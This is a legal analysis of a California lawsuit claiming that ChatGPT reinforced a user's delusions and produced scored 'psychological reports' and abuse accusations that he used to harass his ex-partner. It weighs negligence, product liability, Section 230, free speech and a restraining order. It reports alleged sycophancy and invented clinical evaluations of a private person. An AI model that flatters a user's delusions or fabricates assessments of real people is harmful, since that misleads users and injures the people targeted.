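On 29 August OpenAI knew that its software had flagged the account over mass-casualty weapons and that the company had rejected the user's first appeal. It also had the reports about Doe, though it may not have read them. A court may ask whether the flag should have made OpenAI look further, even if a reviewer had found only a harmless theory about breathing.

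By 14 November OpenAI had his strange emails, his link to the Behavioral Score Report and Doe's explanation of what he was doing with it. These may have reached different employees, but a company generally can't claim ignorance of what its employees were told. If a court accepts entrustment at all, letting him keep the account after that date supports the claim much better than restoring the account in August.

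### Whom should OpenAI have warned?

The claim for negligent failure to warn combines two warnings. One is a general notice that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions and write convincing attacks on real people. The other is a personal warning to Doe about the danger from her ex-partner.

A general notice would probably have done little. The user dismissed Doe's advice to stop relying on ChatGPT, so he was unlikely to heed a notice. It might have made her colleagues more sceptical of the reports, although the public copies already carry a banner about unverified content.

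The personal warning has a different problem. Doe already knew that he was harassing her, and he had blind-copied her on his correspondence about the weapons ban. Telling her that OpenAI considered him dangerous would have added little to what she knew.

A warning could have added a lot to what she knew if the conversations contained a plan she was unaware of. If "Violence list expansion" included her address or named members of her family, for example, she could have shown the police something more specific than strange emails, and might have moved or hired guards earlier. Unless the chat logs reveal something like that, this claim is the weakest of the three on causation.

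### If the ban had stood

Under California law, the defendant's carelessness must have been a "substantial factor" in the injury. It need not be the only cause, but it usually isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. In Doe's case, this means comparing what happened with what the user would have done without his ChatGPT account.

A permanent ban on 28 August could not have prevented anything he had already written or sent, including the evaluations Doe had been sent by 2 August. If the most damaging reports reached her colleagues before the ban, Doe can blame GPT-4o's design for them, but not the decision to restore the account.

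It might have prevented reports he wrote between then and his arrest in January. OpenAI would also not have sent him its apology, which her lawyers say reinforced his belief that he was right and everybody else was wrong. That effect is plausible but hard to measure because he already believed that powerful people were watching him. He might equally have taken the ban as more proof of a conspiracy.

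The ex-partner could have gone to another chatbot. OpenAI says that after several safety replies the Tumbler Ridge shooter, Van Rootselaar, wrote that she disliked the new ChatGPT and would use other AI tools, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. If that is correct, a determined user can quickly switch to another company's product. Van Rootselaar had also opened a second account after her ban.

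Doe's ex-partner would still have lost the memories ChatGPT had stored about him if he had switched chatbots, and a new one might have contradicted him for a while, as ChatGPT once did. He could have pasted in his files to bring it up to date, but a different model might have given him different answers. The question is how much harassment the switch would have prevented, and for how long.

A ban on 14 November would probably have prevented less, because her lawyers describe mainly voicemails and texts from the two months between then and his arrest.

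Courts reject causal chains that depend on too much guesswork. In a 2015 case against California's Department of State Hospitals, a man had raped and murdered a woman four days after his release from prison. Her sister argued that the department should have had two experts evaluate him instead of one. The state's Supreme Court found the link between the missing evaluation and the murder too speculative, because both experts would have had to recommend detention, and lawyers and a court would then have had to act on their recommendations. Doe's chain is shorter because OpenAI could ban the user by itself, but she must still show that losing ChatGPT would have changed his behaviour.

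The chat logs could provide much of that evidence. Doe's lawyers should compare the number of documents about her before and after 29 August, then match each one with the date he sent it. The case for causation would be much stronger if he used ChatGPT to draft the voicemails or discussed them with it first. If he never mentioned her after August, this part of her case would be very weak.

The ex-partner's crimes would not automatically free OpenAI from liability. A third person's crime breaks the causal chain only if the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen that kind of crime, and harassment was what Doe had reported. The bomb threats are a different kind of crime, but the filings don't connect them with her injuries.

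His share of the blame could still greatly reduce what OpenAI pays. Under Proposition 51, which California voters approved in 1986, each defendant pays for emotional distress only in proportion to its own fault, and a jury can count the fault of someone the plaintiff hasn't sued. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a man shot outside a bar sued the bar over poor security. The jury put 75 per cent of the fault on the gunman, 20 per cent on the bar and 5 per cent on the victim. If a jury valued Doe's distress at $1 million and gave OpenAI a 20 per cent share, the company would pay $200,000.

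### Distress without physical injury

California allows people to recover for emotional distress without a physical injury, but showing that a company's carelessness caused the distress is not always enough. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), a doctor wrongly diagnosed a woman with syphilis and told her to inform her husband. The husband could sue for his emotional distress and the damage to his marriage because the doctor's instruction was directed at him too. The distress had to be serious, meaning more than a reasonable person could be expected to cope with.

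The California Supreme Court set tighter limits in *Potter v. Firestone Tire and Rubber* (1993). Neighbours of a landfill had drunk water contaminated by a tyre factory's waste and feared they would get cancer. The court said nobody has a general duty to avoid causing distress. A plaintiff normally has to show that the distress came from the breach of some other duty and, with rare exceptions, that the breach threatened physical injury.

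Doe's fear of being killed could meet that test, since the user had warned her that she might not walk away with her "legs intact". Her panic attacks and thoughts of suicide are also serious. She would have more difficulty recovering damages in negligence for her humiliation over a fake psychological report, because the report threatened her reputation and not her body.

Damage to reputation normally belongs in a defamation claim, which has its own rules about falsehood and fault. A court may refuse to let Doe avoid those rules by calling the same injury negligence. Her claim for lost business may also fail, because the California Supreme Court held in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that local businesses could not recover in negligence for income they lost during a huge gas leak that had not injured them or damaged their property.

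Under these limits, Doe could most easily recover in negligence for the terror of the death threats, where ChatGPT's known contribution is smallest, and would have the most difficulty recovering for the reports, which ChatGPT wrote. Her best response is to argue that the threats and reports were parts of one stalking campaign, in which each report to a colleague or relative made the later threats more frightening. That argument would need evidence that the reports themselves made her fear for her safety, but her November email describes "severe distress, humiliation, psychological harm, and anxiety attacks" without saying that she feared an attack.

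## Product liability, unfair competition and OpenAI's likely defences

Doe's other three claims don't require proof that OpenAI was careless. Two are for strict product liability, under which a company can owe compensation for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. The third is under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), makes all three claims against OpenAI and Altman.

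Strict liability could also cover the reports from the summer of 2025, which OpenAI's later decisions about the account can't have caused. But Doe first has to show that ChatGPT is a product.

### Is ChatGPT a product?

Strict liability developed around cars, power tools and other physical goods, and courts have generally not applied it to services or ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because product law covers the physical book and not the information in it. The court suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to work as designed.

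ChatGPT is mass-market software, but what allegedly hurt Doe was text.

The leading chatbot ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that the app was a service, but Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, let the product claims go ahead in May 2025. According to *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (Edwards, Saxon and Harmon, 2025), she treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in its design, not the ideas or expression within it.

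Lawyers disagree about how much Conway's ruling resolved. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. Conway was only deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, and the case settled before the court reached the merits. A judge can't consider a defendant's evidence about its corrective measures at that early stage, as the law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Her ruling also doesn't bind a California court.

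Given Conway's distinction between design and expression, Doe's lawyers would do best to focus on GPT-4o's general tendency to agree with its user, which looks like a design flaw. A sentence accusing Doe of "covert psychological abuse" looks like expression, but they could present it as evidence of that flaw.

California's state courts have been less receptive to product liability claims. In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court ruled that social media platforms are not products under product liability law, but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. A month later, a federal judge in Oakland hearing similar cases considered the apps feature by feature and allowed some product liability claims.

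Robert Tauler told the Daily Journal that Doe's complaint seemed to be "cribbing" from the social media litigation, where a jury found in March 2026 that Meta and Google had designed Instagram and YouTube negligently. That verdict shows that jurors will blame an app's design for psychological harm, but it is less useful for Doe's strict liability claims because the jury found negligence. Even so, McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) see courts moving away from the old assumption that software is a service.

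No judge appears to have decided the question in California's ChatGPT cases. In San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 lawsuits on 3 February and paused all challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping, while the Raine family and the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it.

The group of lawsuits has kept growing. In July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen lawsuits to become 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, expected three more suits to join in October. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported on 1 December that the families were still finding out whether OpenAI could be held legally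 responsible.

Doe sued two months after Murphy's order, so her case is not one of the 12. The court could add it, since the group already includes the Adams case, whose victim wasn't the user either. She would then probably wait longer for a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product.

Her negligent entrustment claim is also in tension with the argument that ChatGPT is a product. For that claim, her lawyers argue that OpenAI controlled the user's access and could have cut it off at any time, but continuing control is typical of a service. They can plead both theories, and a judge could accept that ChatGPT has features of both a product and a service. The European Union has settled the question by legislation, with a new product liability directive that expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

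### Recovering as a bystander

If ChatGPT is a product, it won't matter much that Doe never used it. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the drive shaft of a nearly new car came loose and the car hit another. The California Supreme Court held that people in the other car could sue the manufacturer if injury to bystanders was reasonably foreseeable. The court thought bystanders deserved even more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect a product or choose a reputable brand.

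That reasoning fits Doe well. She didn't choose ChatGPT, and she had urged the user to stop relying on it. OpenAI could also foresee that some customers would use it against other people, since its own rules prohibited harassment.

Her type of injury is a bigger problem. *Elmore* involved physical injuries from a car crash. In *Seely v. White Motor* (1965), the same court had refused to extend strict liability to purely financial losses, after a truck's violent bouncing cost its owner business. Doe claims distress, a damaged reputation and lost work, but no physical injury. A judge could accept that ChatGPT is a defective product and still reject her claim for this reason.

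### Two tests for a defective design

A plaintiff can win under either of California's two tests, which come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), in which falling lumber injured a man as he jumped from a high-lift loader on a building site.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Doe's lawyers argue that nobody expects a helpful AI system to reinforce delusions. This argument is persuasive for the alleged helicopter reply, since most people would not expect ChatGPT to tell a frightened man that he was under surveillance.

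The argument is weaker for the reports. Many people probably expect ChatGPT to write something nasty about an ex if asked, just as they expect a word processor to print it. They might be more surprised by the invented scores and clinical language.

OpenAI can also rely on *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), which limits this test to cases where everyday experience is enough to judge a product's safety. Jurors know from experience that a car shouldn't explode at a red light, but they may need an engineer to explain how a language model should respond to a false belief in the middle of a very long conversation.

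The other test weighs a design's risks against its benefits. It is unusually generous to plaintiffs, because once Doe shows that the design caused her injury, OpenAI has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. *Barker* lists five factors for a jury to consider:

| Factor | In Doe's favour | In OpenAI's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of the danger | Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother after ChatGPT endorsed his delusions | Doe has no physical injury |
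| Likelihood of harm | OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania | The estimate counts people who seemed ill, not people ChatGPT made worse |
| Feasibility of a safer design | OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update within days and later reported better replies from GPT-5 | No design can stop every determined user |
| Cost of a safer design | Refusing to score private people would be cheap | Watching every long conversation for delusions would not |
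| Drawbacks of a safer design | Few people need a scored psychological report on an ex | A stricter model might reject fiction or honest questions about a partner |

ChatGPT has about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07 per cent is about 560,000 people. Even if ChatGPT worsened the condition of only one in 100 of them, that would be about 5,600 people a week.

The result depends on which alternative design the jury compares with GPT-4o. The complaint proposes several, including a rule against false premises, a system that automatically ends dangerous conversations and a refusal to characterise real, named people. OpenAI could defend itself fairly well against the broadest version of the last proposal, because that version would stop ChatGPT from summarising a politician's career. OpenAI would have much more difficulty justifying a "Final Integrity Score" for a private person. Doe's lawyers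 also point out that OpenAI already used firm refusals for copyright and other restricted content, so it can't easily call them impossible.

Under strict liability, Doe could also use OpenAI's later safety improvements to show that a safer ChatGPT was possible in 2025. California normally keeps evidence of such improvements out of negligence trials, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability, and let the jury hear that a manufacturer had switched a gearbox part from aluminium to iron after a crash. OpenAI's improvements wouldn't prove that a safer version would have changed this user's behaviour, and Doe needs the chat logs for that.

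### Would a warning have changed anything?

Doe's second product claim is that ChatGPT lacked adequate warnings. Under *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, a manufacturer must warn of risks it knew about or could have known about from the best scientific knowledge available when it sold the product. Doe doesn't have to show that leaving out the warning was unreasonable, which is the main difference from her negligence claim.

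She should be able to prove that OpenAI could have known of the risk, because it wrote about "sycophantic AIs" in 2023, before it released GPT-4o. Causation is much harder to prove. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother who couldn't read English gave her baby aspirin without asking anyone to translate the label, and the baby became severely ill. The family's claim failed partly because a better warning in English would have made no difference to someone who never read it.

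As with the negligence claim, a notice would probably have had little effect on the user by July 2025. A warning when he started using GPT-4o might have helped more, since warned listeners did better in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues. But the simulated listeners never forgot the warning, as a real user might within a week.

A warning might have worked better on the people who received the reports. ChatGPT could have included a sentence in each report saying that it was based on one side's account and that ChatGPT could not assess anyone. A manager who read that might have thrown the report away. The user could have deleted the sentence, but he left in ChatGPT's offer of a PDF, which suggests he did not edit carefully.

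The failure-to-warn claim is clearly the weaker of Doe's two product claims. She already knew about the danger. She asserts in the complaint that warnings would have led users, third parties and OpenAI itself to intervene earlier, but she doesn't describe what any of them would have done differently.

### What the Unfair Competition Law can do for her

Doe's lawyers rely on all three branches of the UCL. They allege that OpenAI acted unlawfully by breaking other laws, unfairly by putting engagement ahead of safety, and fraudulently by presenting ChatGPT as safe and neutral.

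The fraud theory is the least promising. OpenAI's statements might well have misled the public, but under the *Tobacco II Cases* (2009), a private plaintiff suing over deception generally has to show that she herself relied on the deceptive statements. Nothing in the complaint suggests that Doe trusted ChatGPT because of what OpenAI said about it.

The unfairness theory largely repeats the risk-benefit test. California courts disagree about the exact definition of "unfair" in consumer cases, but one common approach weighs the harm from a practice against its usefulness. A judge who rejects the design claim under the risk-benefit test is therefore unlikely to accept the unfairness claim.

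Doe must also have lost money or property because of the practice. California voters added that requirement in 2004, after lawyers had used the UCL to extract settlements from small businesses on behalf of people who had lost nothing. Distress and humiliation don't count as losses of money or property. Doe alleges damage to her business, but gives no figure and names no lost client.

Her security costs could be better evidence. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court included having to pay for something that would otherwise have been unnecessary among its examples of qualifying losses. Doe's lawyers have said she has armed guards. If she pays for them herself and can connect the need for them to ChatGPT, even a modest bill would be enough.

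Doe can't recover damages under the UCL. A court can order a company to return money it took from the plaintiff, but OpenAI took none from Doe because the user paid for the subscription. The claim is therefore useful mainly for seeking a permanent court order, which a judge would decide on without a jury.

### Did ChatGPT practise psychology without a licence?

The unlawful branch lets a private person enforce a law even if that law gives her no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a campaign group used the UCL to sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal law against it didn't allow private lawsuits. Doe's lawyers also list negligence and product liability as unlawful acts, but courts have often refused to base claims under this branch on common-law wrongs. The licensing theory is more useful because it relies on a separate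 statute.

Section 2903 of California's Business and Professions Code prohibits practising psychology without a licence. Doe's lawyers quote from its definition of psychotherapy, which refers to modifying maladaptive "feelings, conditions, attitudes, and behaviors", but their complaint leaves out the statute's requirement of a "professional relationship". The omission matters because OpenAI will argue that it never had such a relationship with the user, let alone with Doe.

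The section's general definition of practising psychology fits Doe's claim better. It includes constructing, administering and interpreting tests of personality, emotions and motivation, and a report that scores her on twelve dimensions of character looks a lot like an attempt to do that. Nathan Mubasher, the attorney who commented for the Daily Journal, called the allegation about the fake reports "the most legally viable novel theory" in the complaint.

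OpenAI has good defences here. A magazine that prints a personality quiz isn't practising psychology, and neither is a friend who calls someone a narcissist. A very broad reading of section 2903 would make it illegal for software to discuss emotions. The reports' scores were also worthless as tests, which makes them less like a psychological service, though more misleading.

A newer Californian law, AB 489, prohibits AI products from using terms that imply a healthcare licence. It took effect on 1 January 2026, after the known reports, and the reports' label, "Analytical AI Framework", includes no claim to a licence. OpenAI could argue that legislators passed AB 489 because the older licensing laws didn't clearly cover chatbots. Doe could answer that the legislators were adding to those laws, not replacing them.

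Other plaintiffs are making similar arguments about medicine. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports a suit alleging that OpenAI broke California law when ChatGPT advised a man on mental health treatment. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman who died allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to taper off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) describes a 19-year-old student's overdose after GPT-4o allegedly acted as his "drug coach".

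These cases fit licensing law better than Doe's does. In them, the chatbot allegedly advised people about their own treatment, as a doctor would. Doe never asked for an assessment and received no advice. But licensing laws also protect the public from bad assessments, and a false psychological evaluation can harm someone who didn't ask for it.

A negligence claim based on the Business Code may be a better strategy for Doe because it could get her damages, which she can't get under the UCL. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from another of the San Francisco suits, includes such a claim separately from its UCL claim. In California, breaking a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred and to protect people like the plaintiff.

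### Section 230 and who wrote the reports

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". The law defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. OpenAI can therefore use this defence only for words that came from somebody else. It raised Section 230 as one of its defences to the Raine family's suit.

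*Herrick v. Grindr* (2019) shows how strong the defence is when a service only carries other people's content. Matthew Herrick's ex-boyfriend made fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr and invited strangers to Herrick's home and workplace for sex, and about 1,100 men came. Herrick and others complained to Grindr roughly 100 times, but it didn't stop the ex-boyfriend. Herrick sued Grindr over defective design and a failure to warn, much as Doe has sued OpenAI. A federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of those claims because they would have made Grindr liable for profiles the ex-boyfriend had written.

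Doe's case differs from Herrick's because ChatGPT wrote much of what her ex-partner sent. If Grindr's software had invented the profiles, the court could hardly have called them someone else's content. Doe's complaints didn't give OpenAI more warning than Grindr had, since she complained once and Herrick's side complained about 100 times.

*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, supports the defence side by arguing that Section 230 should extend to generative AI. It builds on cases about recommendation software. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died after buying drugs through a website that had recommended a discussion group to him. The court protected the website because its recommendations treated all content alike. On this view, ChatGPT is also a neutral tool that processes whatever its user supplies. In a more cautious follow-up, the firm warns that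 a platform that does more to shape its output has a greater risk of losing Section 230 protection.

OpenAI might also say that ChatGPT only rearranges its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this "remix" defence should fail when the false information didn't exist before the chatbot produced it. The 26 per cent score is a good example, unless the user typed that number himself.

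Neither side's position covers everything in Doe's complaint. If the user wrote an accusation and ChatGPT repeated it, both may be responsible for the sentence. Goldman, quoted in Reason, suggests that the law could treat a model and the user prompting it as "some kind of co-creators", a category without clear precedent. Under the statute's "in part" wording, co-creation should normally remove OpenAI's protection, but a court might still treat correcting a user's grammar differently from inventing evidence for his accusation.

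At the other extreme, if ChatGPT converted the threatening sentence into Base64, it changed the characters without adding meaning, so OpenAI would have a strong argument that the threat was entirely the user's.

The decision to restore his account is less straightforward. Goldman (2026), in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, says that the statute protects a service's decision to leave material up as much as its decision to remove it. OpenAI could describe restoring an account, or ignoring Doe's request for a ban, as a similar choice. But those decisions let the user get more text from ChatGPT. If that text counts as OpenAI's own content, keeping the account open wasn't a decision about publishing someone else's content.

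Recent experience suggests that OpenAI shouldn't depend on Section 230. Character.AI didn't raise it in *Garcia*, and a commentator told Fortune (2025) that this was a kind of recognition that the defence was probably invalid for chatbots. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter report that the March 2026 ruling in *Bouck v. Meta* may leave platforms unprotected when their own generative AI produces advertising. The *Bouck* case number carries the initials of Judge Seeborg, who also has the federal suit over Soelberg's suicide. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes judges as increasingly reluctant to apply the statute at the dismissal stage. None of this is binding in Doe's case, but a ruling that Section 230 covers the reports would now be surprising.

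### What a promise can change

OpenAI's own statements could matter even where Section 230 applies. In *Barnes v. Yahoo*, a case over fake profiles posted by an ex-boyfriend, the appeals court let the plaintiff pursue her claim over Yahoo's promise because it concerned the company's own commitment and did not treat Yahoo as a publisher. The trial court then refused to dismiss the claim.

The same appeals court made this distinction again in *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024). Yolo, an anonymous messaging app, had told users that it would ban bullies and reveal their identities. A teenager who received abusive messages died by suicide, and his family alleged that Yolo had ignored requests for help. The court allowed claims that Yolo had misrepresented what it would do but held that Section 230 barred the product liability claims, so alleging that an app is defective evidently does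 not always avoid the statute.

Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, describes the wider trend as a change in how plaintiffs frame their claims, not a general retreat from Section 230. Doe hasn't yet used the framing that worked for Barnes and Bride's family. OpenAI told her that it was "carefully reviewing the information provided". If its records show that nobody reviewed anything, that statement was either false or a promise OpenAI soon broke. Doe could add a claim for misrepresentation, but she would have to show that she relied on the reply and lost something as a result.

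### Free speech

OpenAI may argue that ChatGPT's output is speech, so the First Amendment limits when a court can make the company pay for it. Character Technologies made this argument in *Garcia*, and Conway allowed it to invoke its users' right to receive speech. But she wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" and left the question open for later in the case. Courthouse News overstated her decision when it summarised it as a ruling that language models are not speech.

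FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, objected in a court brief that Conway had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. It has a point, because people read ChatGPT's answers for the information and ideas in them, and a government order banning answers about an election would raise free-speech concerns. Readers still have an interest in receiving the words even if no human wrote them.

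Even if a judge accepts that the reports are speech, OpenAI could still lose. The First Amendment doesn't protect threats, and it allows damages for false statements that injure someone's reputation. Courts also give less protection to speech about a private person's private life, such as the reports on Doe, than to speech on public issues.

The First Amendment would still complicate the product claims. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that states may not impose liability without fault for defamation. A later decision left it unclear whether that limit covers purely private matters. Strict liability is liability without fault, so OpenAI can argue that Doe is trying to use product law to get what defamation law wouldn't allow. In *Blatty v. New York Times* (1986), a novelist sued because the newspaper had left his book off its bestseller list, and California's Supreme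 Court held that a plaintiff can't escape these constitutional limits by relabelling a claim about harmful falsehoods.

Adding a defamation claim would therefore make sense, but OpenAI has defeated one before, in the Georgia case *Walters v. OpenAI*. The judge relied partly on ChatGPT's disclaimers and held that no reasonable reader would have taken its output as fact. But the only reader in that case was a journalist who had read the warnings and soon realised the output was wrong, while the user in Doe's case sent his reports to people who may never have used ChatGPT.

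### Blaming the user or the machine

OpenAI has already argued, in the Raine case, that a teenage user's misuse of ChatGPT caused his suicide (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The argument should be easier to make about the user in Doe's case, an adult who allegedly broke OpenAI's rules to hurt someone else.

In California, misuse is a complete defence to strict liability only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's rules against harassment are evidence that it foresaw this kind of misuse. Doe's lawyers are somewhat inconsistent, since they accuse the user of violating those rules but also describe his use as "consistent with the intended and foreseeable use" of ChatGPT. To defeat this defence, they need to show only that his use was foreseeable, not that OpenAI intended it.

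Reason quotes a fairer version of the misuse defence from the law professor Jess Miers, who finds it hard to blame a company when its safeguards were reasonable and a user deliberately got round them. The known facts don't fit that description, because the user seems to have asked for the reports directly and received them.

Since 1 January 2026, a California law called AB 316 has also barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI couldn't, for example, tell a jury that it isn't responsible because GPT-4o acted autonomously when it called Doe an abuser.

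AB 316 probably won't affect Doe's case much. It expressly lets companies dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault, so OpenAI can still blame the user. Most of the events also happened in 2025, before the law took effect. A judge would have to decide whether AB 316 only regulates the arguments in a lawsuit filed in 2026 or changes the legal consequences of earlier conduct. California courts avoid applying a law in the second way unless the legislature clearly intended it.

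### Altman's personal liability

A chief executive isn't personally liable for everything his company does, so Doe would have to show that Altman took part in the wrongful conduct, directed it or knowingly allowed it. Strict liability is even harder to apply to him, because it covers businesses that make or sell a product, and officers don't normally count as sellers.

The complaint doesn't say which safety protocols he allegedly bypassed before GPT-4o's launch in 2024, or how following them would have stopped the model from flattering this user. It also doesn't allege that he knew about the ban, the restored account or Doe's email.

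*Garcia* offers limited guidance. The plaintiff sued Character.AI's founders and alleged that they personally wrote much of the code, but Conway considered only whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over them and postponed even that decision. Altman lives in California, so he can't make the same objection, but Doe has alleged less about his role than Garcia did about the founders'.

Her lawyers still have a practical reason to focus on him, because they want punitive damages. In California, these require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. To get them from a company over an employee's conduct, a plaintiff generally has to show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in it, authorised it or approved it afterwards. A customer support worker called Jomar wouldn't qualify. The 2024 launch is the only decision in the complaint that Doe's lawyers attribute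 to someone senior enough, but it is the one least directly connected to what happened to her.

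## The emergency order: blocking the account and releasing the chat logs

The criminal court ordered the user's release on 8 April 2026. On 10 April, Doe's lawyers applied for a temporary restraining order (TRO), an emergency order that lasts until a fuller hearing. Judge Harold Kahn heard the application on 13 April and set the fuller hearing for 6 May, when the court could replace the TRO with a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the lawsuit is pending.

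### How a California judge decides

Someone seeking a temporary restraining order must show, in a sworn statement based on personal knowledge, that she is in immediate danger or faces harm that money couldn't repair later. The judge then considers how likely she is to win at trial and compares the harm she would suffer without the order with the harm it would do to the defendant.

Edelson PC explains in the application that these factors work on a sliding scale, so a very strong showing on one makes up for a weaker showing on the other. But California courts won't grant an injunction on a claim that has no chance of succeeding, however great the danger.

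Doe had good evidence of danger. She could swear to the voicemails and the text asking who was going to kill her, and the man who sent them was about to go free. Her evidence that ChatGPT added to the danger was weaker, since he had made those threats by phone and text. Her lawyers called it "a certainty" that he would go straight back to ChatGPT, which was likely, but nobody could swear to it. They also wrote that ChatGPT had begun consulting on violent plans against other people, but their only evidence was the two conversation titles, one of which probably refers to his theory about sleep apnea.

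Doe's lawyers relied only on the negligence claim to show that she was likely to win at trial, though no court has decided whether OpenAI owed her a duty of care. They spent more effort arguing that the order would not harm OpenAI at all. They said that suspending one account takes a click and that the lawsuit already obliged OpenAI to preserve the logs. OpenAI could hardly reply that a suspension would hurt it, since it had already suspended her ex-partner's account.

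Because the case involved death threats and suspending the account would do almost no harm, a judge could have granted the suspension even if he expected Doe to lose at trial. The order is therefore poor evidence that she will win. The public accounts of the hearing don't give Kahn's reasons.

The sliding scale suits the suspension better than the release of the logs. OpenAI can restore an account, but it can't undo the disclosure of a man's private conversations. California judges are also more cautious about orders that make a defendant do something new than about orders that keep things as they are. The suspension kept things as they were, while the release of the logs required something new and was due almost three weeks before the fuller hearing.

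Doe's lawyers also asked for expedited discovery, an early exchange of evidence, which gave them a second legal basis for requesting the logs. To get it, a plaintiff mainly needs a good reason not to wait, and Doe's lawyers had one because they needed the logs to argue for the preliminary injunction. The release is easier to justify if Kahn ordered it on that basis.

### What Doe requested and what she got

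Doe made five requests. The middle column shows what OpenAI's lawyers offered on 9 April, "pending a full review", and the last shows what the press and Volokh reported from the hearing.

| Doe's request | OpenAI's offer | Judge Kahn's order |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the user access to ChatGPT and all other OpenAI products | Suspend his accounts | Keep the accounts suspended until the 6 May hearing |
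| Make sure he has not created new accounts | Take some steps to stop him starting new ones | None reported |
| Tell Doe if he tries to access ChatGPT | No commitment | None reported |
| Tell other potential victims and the police if he seems to pose a threat | No commitment | None reported |
| Preserve his complete chat logs and activity records and give them to Doe | No commitment to hand them over | Give the chat logs to her lawyers by 17 April |

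The Decoder, citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI had agreed to block the account and rejected the rest. This slightly understates the offer, because OpenAI also offered to try to prevent new accounts. Doe wanted it to "ensure" that none existed, which OpenAI probably couldn't have guaranteed, since it had missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. Because disobeying a court order can be punished as contempt, a judge would do better to order reasonable efforts.

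After the hearing, Jay Edelson said the judge had needed less than one business day to do "what OpenAI refused to do for months", according to Bloomberg Government. The criticism is fair for the five months after Doe's report, but the account was already suspended when Kahn ruled. His order meant that OpenAI could no longer restore it at will, which Doe had good reason to want after the reversal in August.

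The order didn't keep the user away from ChatGPT completely, because in 2024 OpenAI began letting people use a basic version without an account. He wouldn't have his stored memories or old conversations there, but he could still paste in one of his reports and ask for another.

### OpenAI defends the user's right to speak

At the hearing, OpenAI argued that blocking the user might violate his right to free speech. According to notes from Volokh's research assistant, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, OpenAI called *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017) the controlling case and said that barring him from ChatGPT for every purpose would be far too broad.

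North Carolina had made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social networks that children could join. The state convicted Lester Packingham, whose sex offense conviction was years old, under this law after he wrote a Facebook post thanking God for the dismissal of his traffic ticket. The US Supreme Court struck down the law without dissent. It held that the state could forbid specific conduct, such as contacting a child, but could not bar people from sites where they read the news, look for work and talk to one another.

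*Packingham* helps OpenAI because Doe's ex-partner also used ChatGPT for things unrelated to her. Most of the files on the list he sent OpenAI concern breathing, smoking or language. He had a right to write about his theories, however mistaken they were.

But the law in *Packingham* applied to thousands of people and many websites, and its restrictions could last for decades. Kahn's order applied to one man and one company for just over three weeks. The user could still post on any social network, search the web and use rival chatbots. That hardly amounts to banishment from the internet, so *Packingham* doesn't control this case as clearly as OpenAI suggested.

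Volokh asks whether a court could also order Google to cut off a person's Gmail account because he had used it to commit crimes. Losing Gmail would probably be worse than losing a chatbot, which is easier to replace, because people couldn't reach him at that address and he may need it to get into his bank account. The comparison still shows why a judge should ask for evidence that the service itself contributed to the harm. Doe had such evidence for the reports, but not for the voicemails.

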